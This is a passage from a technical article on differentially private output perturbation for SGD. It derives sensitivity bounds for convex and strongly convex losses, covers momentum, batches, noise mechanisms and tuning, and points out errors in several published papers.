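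Even with exact probabilities, independent draws need almost three times as much noise as shuffling. The gap is widest for short runs. With the same δ₁, the limit is 9 visits for a single pass, which is 9 times the average, and about 1.5 times the average for 100 passes. Both ways of choosing records are easy to program, so there is little reason to use independent draws with this method. A program that draws with replacement but scales its noise to 2kLη does not have the guarantee it reports, so it is worth checking which way a library chooses records.

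### Step sizes, batches and averages

If the step size varies, the recursion adds up the steps at which the replaced record comes up. For a record in position i of a fixed order,

Δᵢ ≤ 2L(ηᵢ + ηᵢ₊ₘ + … + ηᵢ₊₍ₖ₋₁₎ₘ),

provided that no step exceeds 2/β. When steps shrink over time, the worst position is the first, where the record always meets the largest step of its pass.

Wu and colleagues work out two such schedules, with a constant c between 0 and 1 that limits the early steps. The faster one uses ηₜ = 2/(β(t + m^c)) and gives

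Δ ≤ (4L/β) · Σⱼ 1/(m^c + jm + 1), with j running from 0 to k − 1.

They simplify the sum to 1/m^c + (ln k)/m, but their proof wrongly bounds 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k − 1) by ln k. For k = 2, the left side is 1, while ln 2 is about 0.69. With m = 10,000, c = 0.9 and k = 2, the published formula is about 0.7% below the distance that a linear loss reaches. Replacing ln k with 1 + ln k gives a valid upper bound. Adding up the k terms directly also gives a valid bound, and a more accurate one.

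The slower schedule is ηₜ = 2/(β(√t + m^c)), which gives

Δ ≤ (4L/β) · Σⱼ 1/(√(jm + 1) + m^c).

In the example, with β = 1 and c = 1/2, the faster schedule gives 0.016 and the slower one 0.065. The faster schedule's low figure is a little misleading because its last nine passes do very little training. Its steps have fallen to 0.4% of their initial size by the start of the second pass, so those nine passes add only about 1% to the sensitivity. The slower schedule's steps are still about a quarter of their initial size at the end of the tenth pass.

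Batches reduce the sensitivity much more. Suppose the program cuts the shuffled records into batches of b and averages the gradients in each. The new model is then the average of the b models that the separate records would have produced. For b − 1 of them the distance between the two runs stays at or below Dₜ, and for the replaced record it is at most Dₜ + 2ηL. The average satisfies

Dₜ₊₁ ≤ ((b − 1)/b) · Dₜ + (1/b) · (Dₜ + 2ηL) = Dₜ + 2ηL/b,

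and over k passes this gives Δ ≤ 2kLη/b. With b = 50, the example's bound falls from 0.082 to 0.0016.

The comparison holds η and k fixed. Larger batches mean fewer updates, 12,000 instead of 600,000 here, and people often raise the step size η to compensate. Multiplying η by b returns Δ to its original value, so larger batches help only if the model still trains well when η is raised by less than a factor of b.

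The bound can also grow if the last batch is smaller than the others. Wu and colleagues assume that b divides m, but 60,000 records in batches of 64 leave a final batch of 32. If the program averages over those 32, each record in that batch has twice the usual influence, and a fixed order puts the same records there in every pass, so the bound becomes 2kLη/32. Dividing every batch's gradient sum by 64 restores 2kLη/64.

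Some programs release an average of the models from successive steps instead of the last one. Let w̄ = Σₜ αₜwₜ, where the weights αₜ are non-negative, add up to 1 and do not depend on the data. The triangle inequality gives ‖w̄ − w̄′‖ ≤ Σₜ αₜDₜ, which cannot exceed the bound for the last model. Hardt and colleagues show that weighting all the models equally roughly halves the expected distance. The reduction is smaller in the worst case, where the record comes first in every pass and separates the runs by up to 2ηL throughout the first pass, up to 4ηL throughout the second, and so on. Over k passes, these distances average (k + 1)Lη, compared with the last model's bound of 2kLη. The average is 55% of that bound for ten passes and equal to it for one.

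Shuffling again before each pass does not change the bound at a constant step size, because every pass still contains the replaced record exactly once. Projecting onto a convex set after each update also preserves the bound, as long as the choice of set does not depend on the data. Hardt and colleagues prove this for a wider family of operations called proximal steps. One of these is soft-thresholding, which moves every parameter towards zero by a fixed amount and sets any parameter smaller than that amount to zero. A program can therefore train sparse models and still use the bound 2kLη, with L computed from the data loss alone.

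The next table starts from the example with m = 60,000, L = 1, η = 1/√m, k = 10 and b = 1, and changes one thing at a time except where it says otherwise:

| Change | Bound on Δ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.082 |
| 20 passes | 0.163 |
| Softmax regression, with L = √2 | 0.115 |
| Ten times as many records, with η still 1/√m | 0.026 |
| Step size 1/√T instead of 1/√m | 0.026 |
| Batches of 50 | 0.0016 |
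| Batches of 50 and a step size 50 times larger | 0.082 |
| Equal average of all the models | 0.045 |

More data lowers the bound only if η shrinks as m grows. With η fixed, the bound is the same for 600,000 records as for 60,000. Wu and colleagues note that a "constant" step size in convergence theory usually does shrink with m or T. With η = 1/√T, the bound becomes 2L√(k/m), so doubling the number of passes k raises it by only 41%.

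### Momentum

Many training programs add momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. In its simplest form, called heavy-ball or Polyak momentum, the program keeps a running total v of past gradients:

vₜ₊₁ = μvₜ + ∇ℓ(wₜ; zₜ), wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηvₜ₊₁,

where μ is between 0 and 1, often 0.9. Setting μ = 0 gives ordinary SGD.

With momentum, the growth recursion no longer applies, because two models can have the same parameters but different running totals, and an update on a shared record then moves them apart. Under the linear loss, a gradient that enters v is added to the parameters with weight η at once, then ημ, then ημ², and so on, for a total weight of η/(1 − μ). Each visit to the replaced record can therefore separate the runs by nearly 2ηL/(1 − μ). Any valid bound for SGD with momentum must be at least about 2kLη/(1 − μ), which is 0.82 in the example at μ = 0.9.

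Hardt and colleagues left the stability of momentum methods as an open question in 2016 and suspected that momentum might make models generalise worse. Lei, Wang and Yuan answer the question for smooth convex losses and any fixed μ below 1 in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026). They prove that momentum worsens their stability bound by a factor of at most about 1/(1 − μ)^(3/2), which is about 32 when μ = 0.9. Part of this factor comes from the larger effective step, which is 10η at that value of μ. The theorem also holds only for small steps. For heavy-ball momentum with μ = 0.9, η can be at most about 0.0025/β, which is about 1/800 of the limit for ordinary SGD.

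This result explains why momentum need not ruin generalisation, but it does not give a sensitivity bound. Lei and colleagues bound the mean squared distance between the two models, averaged over the random draws, over which record changes, and over datasets drawn from some distribution. A distance of 1 in one case out of a million and 0 in all the others gives a root mean square of only 0.001. δ might cover that one case if it comes from an unlucky sequence of draws, but not if it comes from an unusual dataset, because differential privacy has to hold for that dataset too. Their bound also contains the expected training loss, which the data holder would have to estimate from the private records.

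Worst-case results for momentum are less encouraging. For quadratic losses and full-dataset gradients, the 2018 analysis that used the linear loss found that the stability bound grows linearly with the number of updates for heavy-ball momentum and quadratically for Nesterov's accelerated method, which evaluates the gradient at a point further along the current direction. It conjectured that the same growth rates hold for all smooth convex losses. *Algorithmic Instabilities of Accelerated Gradient Descent* (2021) disproved the conjecture for Nesterov's method by constructing a problem on which replacing one record changes the loss by an amount that grows exponentially with the number of updates. The loss changes by at most L times the distance between the models, so that distance must also grow exponentially.

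The exponential example uses full-dataset gradients and a momentum that rises towards 1 during training, so it does not rule out a usable worst-case bound for SGD with a fixed μ. Lei and colleagues describe an earlier worst-case bound for heavy-ball SGD, but it requires strong convexity and a μ close to zero. For losses that are only convex, that earlier work gave a lower bound but no upper bound. A program therefore has to set momentum to zero to use 2kLη. If it leaves μ at 0.9 and still scales the noise to 2kLη, the noise can be ten times too small.

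## Bounding the effect when the loss is strongly convex

If the loss is γ-strongly convex and the step size η is at most 1/β, each update on a shared record multiplies the distance between the two runs by at most 1 − ηγ. Each visit to the replaced record still adds at most 2ηL, but updates on shared records shrink that added distance before the next visit. The total therefore levels off, and the same bound on the sensitivity holds for any number of passes.

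### Constant steps

The worst position for the replaced record is the end of each pass, because no later update then shrinks what the final visit adds. The distance added one pass earlier has gone through m more updates, so at most a fraction q = (1 − ηγ)^m of it remains. At most q² remains of the distance added two passes earlier, and so on. Over k passes this gives

Δ ≤ 2ηL(1 + q + … + q^(k−1)) = 2ηL(1 − q^k)/(1 − q).

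Letting k grow without limit gives the bound that Wu and colleagues state for constant steps:

Δ ≤ 2ηL/(1 − (1 − ηγ)^m).

This expression is at least the larger of 2ηL and 2L/(γm), and at most their sum. The most recent visit contributes 2ηL, and earlier visits contribute roughly 2L/(γm) when the contraction is slow.

A strongly convex loss is also convex, so the earlier bound 2kLη still applies. For short runs with weak contraction, this bound is much smaller than the bound for unlimited passes. The sum over k passes is never larger than either bound, so a program that fixes k in advance should use that sum.

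### Steps that shrink over time

The step size ηₜ = min(1/β, 1/(γt)) gives a simpler result. Once t is at least β/γ, the step is 1/(γt) and the expansion factor is 1 − 1/t, or (t − 1)/t. A visit at update t adds at most 2L/(γt). By the end of training, at update T, the later updates have reduced this to

(2L/(γt)) · (t/(t + 1)) · ((t + 1)/(t + 2)) · … · ((T − 1)/T) = 2L/(γT).

The t cancels, so every visit contributes the same amount to the final distance. Early visits add more but have longer to fade.

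Visits before update β/γ happen while the step is still 1/β. Each adds at most 2L/β, and the updates from β/γ onwards multiply this by at most (β/γ)/T, which again gives 2L/(γT). If training ends before the steps start to shrink, 2L/β is already below 2L/(γT). With k visits and T = km updates,

Δ ≤ k · 2L/(γkm) = 2L/(γm).

The number of passes also cancels. Wu and colleagues use this bound in their algorithm for strongly convex losses, and Kirschte and colleagues use it in the same form, with one record per update.

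The cancellation requires complete passes. A run that stops a tenth of the way through its first pass may already have visited the replaced record, so its bound is 2L/(γT) with T = m/10, ten times the bound for complete passes. Drawing records independently increases the required noise by the same factor as for convex losses, because each visit contributes equally to the bound. In the earlier example with ten passes, allowing for 29 visits instead of 10 multiplies the bound by 2.9.

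### The exact minimiser has the same bound

Let F and F′ be the average losses on two neighbouring datasets, with minimisers w* and w′*. Strong convexity means that the gradient of F changes by at least γ times the distance moved. Since ∇F(w*) and ∇F′(w′*) are both zero,

γ‖w* − w′*‖ ≤ ‖∇F(w′*)‖ = ‖∇F(w′*) − ∇F′(w′*)‖ ≤ 2L/m.

The last step holds because F and F′ differ in a single record, whose weight in the average is 1/m. Dividing by γ gives 2L/(γm), the same bound as for SGD with shrinking steps. SGD therefore needs no more noise than exact minimisation, even after a single pass. The argument about minimisers does not prove this, because it applies only to models that reach the minimum. Kirschte and colleagues give this as a reason for using the SGD bound in their own method.

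For a penalised loss, both proofs can use a smaller constant than L, because the penalty's gradient is the same for every record and cancels. If L₀ bounds the gradient of the loss without the penalty, then Δ ≤ 2L₀/(λm), and the program no longer has to confine the weights to a ball. For logistic regression with records of length at most 1, L₀ = 1 and the bound is 2/(λm), which Chaudhuri and colleagues proved for the exact minimiser. Wu and colleagues set R = 1/λ, which makes L = 1 + λR = 2 and doubles the noise.

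Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Private ERM for Smooth Objectives*, studied gradient descent on the full dataset, where every update averages all m gradients. For constant steps of at most 1/(β + γ), they proved

Δ ≤ 5L(β + γ)/(βγm),

again for any number of updates. This is between 2.5 and 5 times 2L/(γm). The recursion above gives the smaller constant directly: each update adds at most 2ηL/m, and the geometric sum multiplies this by at most 1/(ηγ), so Δ ≤ 2L/(γm). Because the noise does not grow with training time, Zhang and colleagues can run gradient descent until the remaining optimisation error is small compared with the noise. For fixed β and γ, the number of updates this takes grows only with the logarithm of m.

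### What weak regularisation costs

The penalty weight λ has a large effect on the noise. The table gives the bounds for logistic regression with m = 60,000 and R = 1/λ, so that L = 2. The constant step size is η = 1/√m ≈ 0.0041.

| λ | Constant steps, ten passes | Constant steps, any number of passes | Shrinking steps, any number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.147 | 0.675 | 0.667 |
| 0.001 | 0.069 | 0.075 | 0.067 |
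| 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.0067 |

With shrinking steps, reducing λ from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises Δ from about 0.0067 to about 0.67, so the model needs 100 times as much noise. Wu and colleagues recommend trying values of λ between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², and at λ = 10⁻⁵ Δ is 6.7. Leaving the penalty out of L halves every entry in the last column but does not change the comparison.

At λ = 0.0001 the contraction hardly helps. With constant steps, an earlier difference shrinks by only 2.4% per pass, compared with 91% at λ = 0.01. The shrinking schedule contracts faster because its steps are much larger. At λ = 0.0001 its steps stay near 1 for the first 10,000 updates and are still four times the constant step after ten passes. Unpenalised logistic regression with the constant step had a bound of only 0.082 for ten passes, so a weak penalty with the shrinking schedule can require more noise than no penalty.

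A larger λ also pulls the weights towards zero. The earlier argument from Hardt and colleagues bounds the minimiser's length by 118 at λ = 0.0001 and by 11.8 at λ = 0.01. If fitting the data well requires large weights, the stronger penalty makes the model less accurate even before noise is added. More data helps with both the noise and the penalty, since ten times as many records allow a λ ten times smaller at the same Δ.

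### Mini-batches do not divide this bound

Wu and colleagues also claim that batches of b records improve all their sensitivity bounds by a factor of b. This is correct for convex losses, where a record's effect does not fade between visits to it, but wrong for strongly convex losses, because larger batches also mean fewer updates and therefore less contraction.

With batches of b, training makes T = km/b updates. Each visit now adds at most 2L/(bγt), which fades to 2L/(bγT) by the end. Adding up k visits gives

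Δ ≤ k · 2L/(bγT) = k · 2L/(γkm) = 2L/(γm).

The b cancels. Dividing the original bound by b counts the smaller additions but leaves out the lost contraction.

Estimating a mean shows that the divided bound is actually false, and not just unproven. Let the loss be (γ/2)‖w − x‖², with all records x in a ball of radius R. Here β = γ, so the step size is 1/(γt), and the update becomes

wₜ = (1 − 1/t)wₜ₋₁ + (1/t)x̄ₜ,

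where x̄ₜ is the average of the batch. This is the usual formula for a running mean. After any number of complete passes, with any batch size that divides m, SGD returns the exact mean of the dataset. Replacing a record with the one on the opposite side of the ball moves that mean by 2R/m.

The gradient has length at most 2γR, so L = 2γR and the undivided bound is 4R/m, which is safe because it exceeds the real change of 2R/m. Dividing the bound by b = 50 gives 0.08R/m, which is 25 times smaller than the real change. If the noise density changes by a factor of e^ε over a distance of 0.08R/m, it changes by e^(25ε) over 2R/m. A model released with a stated ε of 0.2 would therefore have a true ε of 5, which lets an attacker's confidence rise from 50% to 99.3%.

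Such an improvement is also impossible because, with shrinking steps, long training brings SGD close to the exact minimiser whatever the batch size. The minimiser's sensitivity does not depend on how the program found it, so a valid bound for long runs cannot keep falling as b grows. If b = m, dividing by b would give 2L/(γm²), which is 60,000 times smaller than the minimiser's bound in the example.

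Research on generalisation has produced similar results. In *Stability and Generalization for Minibatch SGD and Local SGD*, Lei, Sun and Liu (2023) proved a bound of order 1/(γm) on the average distance between models trained with mini-batches on strongly convex losses. This bound does not depend on b. They also cite a lower bound of the same order on the uniform stability of SGD. Their bound on the mean squared distance does have a term that falls as b grows. Because their batches come from independent draws, larger batches reduce the random variation in a record's influence but leave its average influence unchanged.

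With constant steps, batches help somewhat. The bound becomes

Δ ≤ (2ηL/b)/(1 − (1 − ηγ)^(m/b)) ≤ 2ηL/b + 2L/(γm),

so b reduces only the part that comes from the latest visit. In the table's example with λ = 0.01, batches of 50 lower the bound for any number of passes from 0.018 to 0.0068, a factor of 2.6. Even this gain depends on leaving η unchanged. Yin, Pananjady and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Diversity*, studied updates that add up the b gradients instead of averaging them, which amounts to multiplying η by b. They found mini-batch SGD to be as stable as single-record SGD up to a certain batch size, not b times more stable.

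For short runs with small constant steps, the convex bound 2kLη/b remains valid and can be much lower. With η = 1/√m, ten passes and b = 50, the bound is 0.0016 for unpenalised logistic regression. The shrinking schedule with L = 2 would need λ of about 0.04 to match it. The mistaken division by b therefore affects the choice between the two approaches, because if it were valid in both cases, λ of about 0.0008 would be enough.

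### The affected experiments and code

In their 2017 experiments, Wu and colleagues divided Δ by the batch size b, usually 50. This was correct for the convex runs, but the strongly convex runs, which added a penalty, used too little noise for the reported ε. This affected both logistic regression and the Huber SVM, with and without a δ. These runs used the MNIST, Protein and Forest Covertype datasets, and the logistic regression runs also used HIGGS and KDDCup-99. Another experiment increased b from 50 to 200 and found accuracy close to that of noiseless training. Over that range, dividing by b cut the noise by a factor of four, while the proven sensitivity bound stayed the same. The accuracy comparisons for the strongly convex runs need to be repeated with the right noise.

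The error also matters for logistic regression at settings the paper used for MNIST (m = 60,000, λ = 0.0001, b = 50 and ten passes). Suppose the replaced record has features u of length 1, labelled +1 in one dataset and −1 in the other, and the features of every other record are perpendicular to u. The other records then have no effect on the weight along u. This weight starts at zero, each visit to the replaced record moves it by roughly η/100, and the penalty shrinks it between visits. The two runs' final weights differ by 0.119 if the record is in the last batch of every pass and by 0.108 if it is in the first, while the divided formula gives a bound of 0.0133.

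For a binary classifier trained this way with δ = 0, the true ε is therefore at least eight times the stated value. It is at most 25 times the stated value, because the bound without the penalty's gradient is 2/(λm) = 0.333. These factors describe the worst case over all possible datasets, which is what ε measures. An attack on the actual MNIST images might reveal much less.

No correction appears to have been published, and later work has repeated the claim. *Boosting Model Performance through Differentially Private Model Aggregation* (Collet, Dadashi and colleagues, 2018) cites the factor of b as the reason for using the strongly convex algorithm with mini-batches. The paper combines models across 38 retail clients of the marketing company Bluecore to help new clients with little data.

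Another problem with their description is that they rescale the final weights to length R even if the weights are shorter, so that the noise will have less impact. During training they use an ordinary projection, which shortens the weights only when their length exceeds R. Lengthening the weights also increases the distance between two models. With R = 100, models at (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) start 0.01 apart and end about 1 apart. Noise scaled to the distance before rescaling would be 100 times too small, so the projection must never lengthen the weights.

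TensorFlow's *Primary symbols*, the public function list of the private-training library TensorFlow Privacy, includes many optimisers for DP-SGD, which adds noise at every update, and a function for logistic regression with a perturbed objective, but no bolt-on optimiser. Anyone using a bolt-on implementation from elsewhere should check whether it divides Δ by b, and mean estimation is a convenient test. The test involves training without noise on two neighbouring datasets, with the replaced record at opposite ends of the ball, and comparing the distance between the results with the sensitivity the program reports. The distance should be 2R/m for every batch size that divides m, so a reported sensitivity below 2R/m is wrong.

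A smaller final batch increases the bound here too. In the earlier example with b = 64, the bound roughly doubles to 2L/(γ · 32 · 938), since each pass has 938 batches. The same remedy works for logistic regression if the program adds the full penalty gradient separately.

### Averaging the models

For convex losses, releasing an average of the models from successive updates never increases the sensitivity bound. Wu and colleagues extend this to strongly convex losses on the grounds that their distance bounds never decrease during training. With shrinking steps, though, the distance is often largest early on. A record visited at the first update of mean estimation separates the runs by up to 2R, and this falls to 2R/t after t updates. Averaging all the models from one pass gives a distance of

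(2R/m)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m).

For m = 60,000 this is about 23R/m, nearly six times the stated bound of 4R/m. The experiments did not depend on this claim, because Wu and colleagues list only mini-batches and projection as the extensions they implemented in them. But their convergence theorem for strongly convex losses uses the averaged model, so its noise term is too small.

Releasing the last model avoids the problem. Averaging only the models from the last of several passes is nearly as good. After ten passes, the average of the models from the tenth has a bound about 5% above 2L/(γm). The steps are already small when that pass reaches the record, so the average includes no large early distance.

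### Stopping when the training error levels off

Since the noise does not depend on k, Wu and colleagues suggest stopping once the training error falls by less than some tolerance, or after a maximum number of passes, and then adding the usual noise. They present this as an advantage over methods that add noise at every update, which have to fix k beforehand.

As with convex losses, the bound applies only to runs with the same number of passes. If one record affects the number of passes, the difference between the released models also includes the effect of the longer run's extra updates.

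For example, consider the loss ½(w − z)² with 10,000 records between 0 and 1, a constant step size of 0.00001 and w starting at 0. The program stops after the first pass that lowers the average training loss by less than 0.01. If every record is 0.33217, the first pass lowers the loss by 0.0100004, so the program continues. The second pass lowers it by 0.0082, and the program stops at w = 0.0602. If one record is replaced with 0, the first pass lowers the loss by only 0.0099984, so the program stops there, at w = 0.0316.

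The two models are 0.0286 apart. With L = 1, the bound for runs of equal length is 0.00021, about 136 times smaller. Decreasing step sizes can have the same problem, since they stay constant for the first β/γ updates.

These numbers were chosen to fall on either side of the tolerance, but a different tolerance would not remove the problem. Suppose we replace the records of a dataset on which the program stops after one pass, one at a time, until we reach a dataset that needs several. At least one replacement must change the number of passes, and differential privacy has to hold for the datasets just before and after it.

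The easiest solution is to choose k without looking at the private data. Extra passes take more computing time but don't require more noise, so the program can make more passes than it is likely to need.

A different stopping rule can also work. Suppose the program computes the gradient of the average loss on the full dataset after each pass, and stops only once its length is at most h. Strong convexity then puts the model within h/γ of the exact minimiser. Two runs that stop this way may make different numbers of passes, but they satisfy

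Δ ≤ 2L/(γm) + 2h/γ.

With h = L/m, this is twice the usual bound. Training cannot have a maximum number of passes, because a run that reaches the maximum before meeting the condition has no such guarantee. Approximate Minima Perturbation, the other private method that Collet and colleagues tested, uses a similar stopping rule. It adds a random term to the objective, stops when the gradient's norm is within a set threshold, and then adds more noise scaled to that threshold.

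## Choosing and adding the noise

Two models that are Δ apart can differ in any direction, so the noise has to mask a shift of length Δ equally in every direction. Both standard methods therefore use noise whose density depends only on its length. The density must fall off exponentially if the guarantee has to hold with δ = 0. If a small δ is acceptable, Gaussian noise works, and for models with many parameters it is much shorter than the noise needed for δ = 0.

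### Exponential noise, for δ = 0

Let w be the trained model. The program draws a noise vector κ with density proportional to exp(−ε‖κ‖/Δ) and releases w + κ. If w′ is the model from the neighbouring dataset, the densities of the same release s under the two datasets have the ratio

exp(−ε‖s − w‖/Δ) / exp(−ε‖s − w′‖/Δ) = exp(ε(‖s − w′‖ − ‖s − w‖)/Δ).

By the triangle inequality, the difference in the exponent is at most ‖w − w′‖, which is at most Δ, so the ratio is at most e^ε for every s.

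To sample this noise:

1. Draw d independent standard normal numbers and divide the resulting vector by its length. This gives a uniformly random direction.
2. Draw a length from the gamma distribution with shape d and scale Δ/ε.
3. Multiply the direction by the length.

The length of the noise vector follows a gamma distribution because the surface area of a sphere of radius r in d dimensions is proportional to r^(d−1). The length therefore has density proportional to r^(d−1)e^(−εr/Δ), as Lowy and Razaviyayn (2021) show in *Output Perturbation for Differentially Private Convex Optimization with Improved Population Loss Bounds*. Its mean is dΔ/ε.

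In the earlier convex example with batches of 50, Δ ≈ 0.0016. With d = 50 parameters and ε = 0.5, the average noise length is 0.16, and 99% of draws are shorter than 0.22. Wu and colleagues quote a looser bound: the length exceeds d ln(d/p)Δ/ε with probability at most p. For p = 0.01, this bound is 1.4, about six times the actual 99th percentile.

Wu and colleagues call this noise "Laplace noise", which may mislead a programmer into adding an independent Laplace draw of scale Δ/ε to each parameter. That scale is large enough only if the absolute differences between the parameters sum to at most Δ. Here Δ bounds the Euclidean distance, and with d parameters the sum can be as much as √d times that distance. With 50 parameters, a stated ε of 0.5 could actually be about 3.5.

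The other mistake comes from their appendix, which describes the direction as a uniform vector in the unit ball, when it should lie on the ball's surface. Taken literally, this makes the noise density infinite at zero, so the privacy guarantee with δ = 0 fails for every finite ε. The method they cite produces a unit vector, so this is probably just a wording error.

### Gaussian noise, for δ above 0

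The Gaussian method adds an independent normal draw to each parameter, with mean 0 and standard deviation

σ = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε.

To see why this works, suppose that w and w′ are Δ apart, and let u be the component of the noise along the line from w′ to w. The logarithm of the density ratio, called the privacy loss, is

(‖s − w′‖² − ‖s − w‖²)/(2σ²) = (Δ² + 2Δu)/(2σ²).

Only u is random, so the privacy loss is also normal, with mean Δ²/(2σ²) and standard deviation Δ/σ. The loss has no upper limit, but the guarantee holds if the loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ. The formula for σ comes from a standard bound on the tail of the normal distribution, and the proof requires ε < 1.

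Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, removed this restriction by working out exactly when Gaussian noise is private. With Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal draw is at most t, the guarantee holds if and only if

Φ(Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/(2σ) − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ.

The first term is the probability that the loss exceeds ε. The older proof uses only this term, but outputs with a high loss also have some probability under the other dataset, and the definition allows e^ε times that probability. Subtracting that product lowers the required noise. Binary search can then find the smallest valid σ.

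With ε = 0.5 and δ = 1/m², or about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, the classical formula gives σ = 13.3Δ and the exact condition gives 11.1Δ. Lowy and Razaviyayn use a closed formula that holds for any ε as long as δ is below 1/2:

σ = Δ(c + √(c² + ε))/(√2 ε), with c² = ln(2/(√(16δ + 1) − 1)).

In the example this gives 12.9Δ.

Lowy and Razaviyayn warn that algorithms using the classical formula when ε > 1 are not private in general. Balle and Wang prove that once ε is large, σ must be at least Δ/√(2ε) for any δ of practical interest, so noise that shrinks as 1/ε eventually becomes too small. According to the exact condition, the classical formula first gives too little noise between ε = 8 and 9 for δ = 10⁻⁵, and just below ε = 10 for the example's δ. At ε = 20, the true δ in the example is about 150 times the stated one. There is little reason to use the classical formula, since the exact condition is easy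 to compute and never needs more noise where the classical formula is valid.

### How the noise grows with the number of parameters

Gaussian noise has a typical length of σ√d, so it grows with √d instead of d. The table keeps Δ, ε and δ as in the example and changes only d:

| Parameters | Exponential noise | Gaussian, classical formula | Gaussian, exact condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
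| 784 | 2.6 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,300 | 22 | 18 |

Gaussian noise changes each parameter by about σ regardless of the number of parameters, d, while exponential noise changes each by about √d · Δ/ε. With these values of ε and δ, however, the exponential noise vector is shorter for models with fewer than about 30 parameters, and exponential noise also has the stronger privacy guarantee.

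Wu and colleagues reduced the 784 features of each MNIST image to 50 by multiplying the image by a random matrix, a technique called random projection. Two datasets that differ in one image still differ in one image after the projection, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee if the matrix does not depend on the data. But the projection can make some image vectors longer, so the program has to limit their lengths after the projection.

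The data holder can also process the noisy model without weakening the privacy guarantee. Balle and Wang shrink the noisy output towards zero, using the known size of the noise, and find that this reduces the error considerably in high dimensions. For a binary linear classifier without an intercept, shrinking all the weights by the same factor changes the predicted probabilities but not the predicted labels.

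### The product-noise proposal

In *Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (December 2025) propose a way to make the noise much shorter. They keep the uniformly random direction but set the length to a constant times the absolute value of a single standard normal draw. Their theorem covers any ε above 0 and any model with more than two parameters, with a tuning constant that sets δ. For large d, the length is about 0.43√d · Δ/ε times the absolute value of that draw.

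At δ = 10⁻⁵, they calculate that this noise is shorter on average than classical Gaussian noise when there are 14 or more parameters. With very many parameters, its expected squared length is about 1/127 that of Gaussian noise. In the million-parameter example, the typical length would fall from 22 to about 1.4.

The proof by Liu and colleagues contains an error, though. The density of the noise at a point is the density of the noise's length divided by the surface area of the sphere with that radius. They compare the densities of the two lengths but treat the two spheres as equally large. This omits a factor of (r′/r)^(d−1), where r and r′ are the distances from the release to the two models and d is the number of parameters. The distances are nearly equal, but the exponent makes the factor large when there are many parameters.

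A simple attack shows that the privacy guarantee fails. Suppose an attacker knows both candidate models before noise is added, considers them equally likely, and guesses whichever is closer to the released model. With a million parameters, a distance of Δ between the candidates, and a stated ε of 0.5, the attacker is right about 82% of the time. If the guarantee held, the attacker would be right at most 62% of the time. The accuracy gains that Liu and colleagues report therefore come with weaker privacy than stated, and the noise is unsafe to use with the published constants.

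### Releasing more than one model

The guarantee covers a single release. If a program makes several releases from the same records, their ε values add up, and so do their δ values. This rule is called basic composition.

Wu and colleagues trained ten MNIST classifiers, each separating one digit from the other nine. Every image affects all ten, so they gave each classifier a tenth of the privacy budget. This made the noise in each about ten times as large.

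With Gaussian noise there is a cheaper way. The ten sets of 50 weights can be treated as one vector of 500, and replacing a record moves this vector by at most √10 · Δ. The program then adds noise once, for the full ε. Kirschte and colleagues go further and train softmax regression as a single model with a single sensitivity bound, which in the convex example is only √2 · Δ. The table shows the total noise length over all 500 weights for an overall ε of 0.5:

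| Method | Exponential noise | Gaussian, classical formula |
|---|---|---|
| Ten classifiers, budget split evenly | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Ten classifiers, one noise vector | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| Softmax regression | 2.3 | 0.7 |

Releasing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, also uses up the privacy budget, and publishing even one without noise voids the guarantee. If the program releases a noisy checkpoint after each of ten passes, the distance after pass j is at most jΔ/10. By the same stacking argument, all ten checkpoints together move by at most Δ√(0.1² + 0.2² + … + 1²), or about 1.96Δ. With Gaussian noise, doubling σ on every checkpoint is therefore enough to preserve the guarantee.

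Releasing the same model repeatedly with fresh noise wastes privacy budget, because anyone can average the copies. Averaging 100 copies reduces the standard deviation of the noise to a tenth.

### Tuning on the private data

Someone has to choose the number of passes, the batch size and the penalty weight λ. If they try several settings on the private data and keep the best, that choice also depends on the data. *How to DP-fy ML* cites work by Papernot and Steinke showing that the chosen settings can reveal outliers in the training data of small SVMs. Choosing the settings on public data from a similar source, or using defaults, avoids this leak.

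When only private data is available, Wu and colleagues use a procedure from Chaudhuri and colleagues. For l candidate settings, it works as follows:

1. Split the dataset into l + 1 equal portions.
2. Train one model on each of the first l portions, each with a different setting, and add noise for the full ε and δ.
3. Count the errors χᵢ that each noisy model makes on the last portion.
4. Release model i with probability proportional to exp(−εχᵢ/2).

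The whole procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private, with no need to add up the budgets of the l models. A record in one of the first l portions affects only one model, and that model already has enough noise. A record in the last portion changes each error count by at most 1. Each weight exp(−εχᵢ/2) and the sum of the weights therefore change by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so each probability changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

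Splitting the data leaves less to train each model. Wu and colleagues tried two numbers of passes and three values of λ, which makes six candidates and seven portions. With 60,000 records, each model trains on about 8,570. For strongly convex losses with shrinking steps, the sensitivity bound 2L/(γm) becomes seven times as large. The selection is fairly accurate. At ε = 0.5, the procedure is about 1/150 as likely to pick a model with 20 more errors than the best as it is to pick the best one. Retraining on the full dataset with the winning setting would add another ε to the privacy loss.

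Papernot and Steinke also developed a method that lets every candidate train on the full dataset. It randomly chooses the number of trials and their settings, then releases the best model. According to *How to DP-fy ML*, if the number of trials follows a Poisson distribution, the privacy loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials. Under basic composition, six trials would have a total privacy loss of 6ε. The logarithmic bound does not apply when the program uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next setting, as Bayesian tuning tools do.

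Redrawing the noise until the noisy model performs well on private data is also a form of tuning, and the ε for a single draw does not account for it.

### Seeds, rounding and timing

The proofs assume that nobody can predict the noise and that computers handle real numbers exactly. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) calls the pitfalls of turning the mathematics into working systems "privacy hazards".

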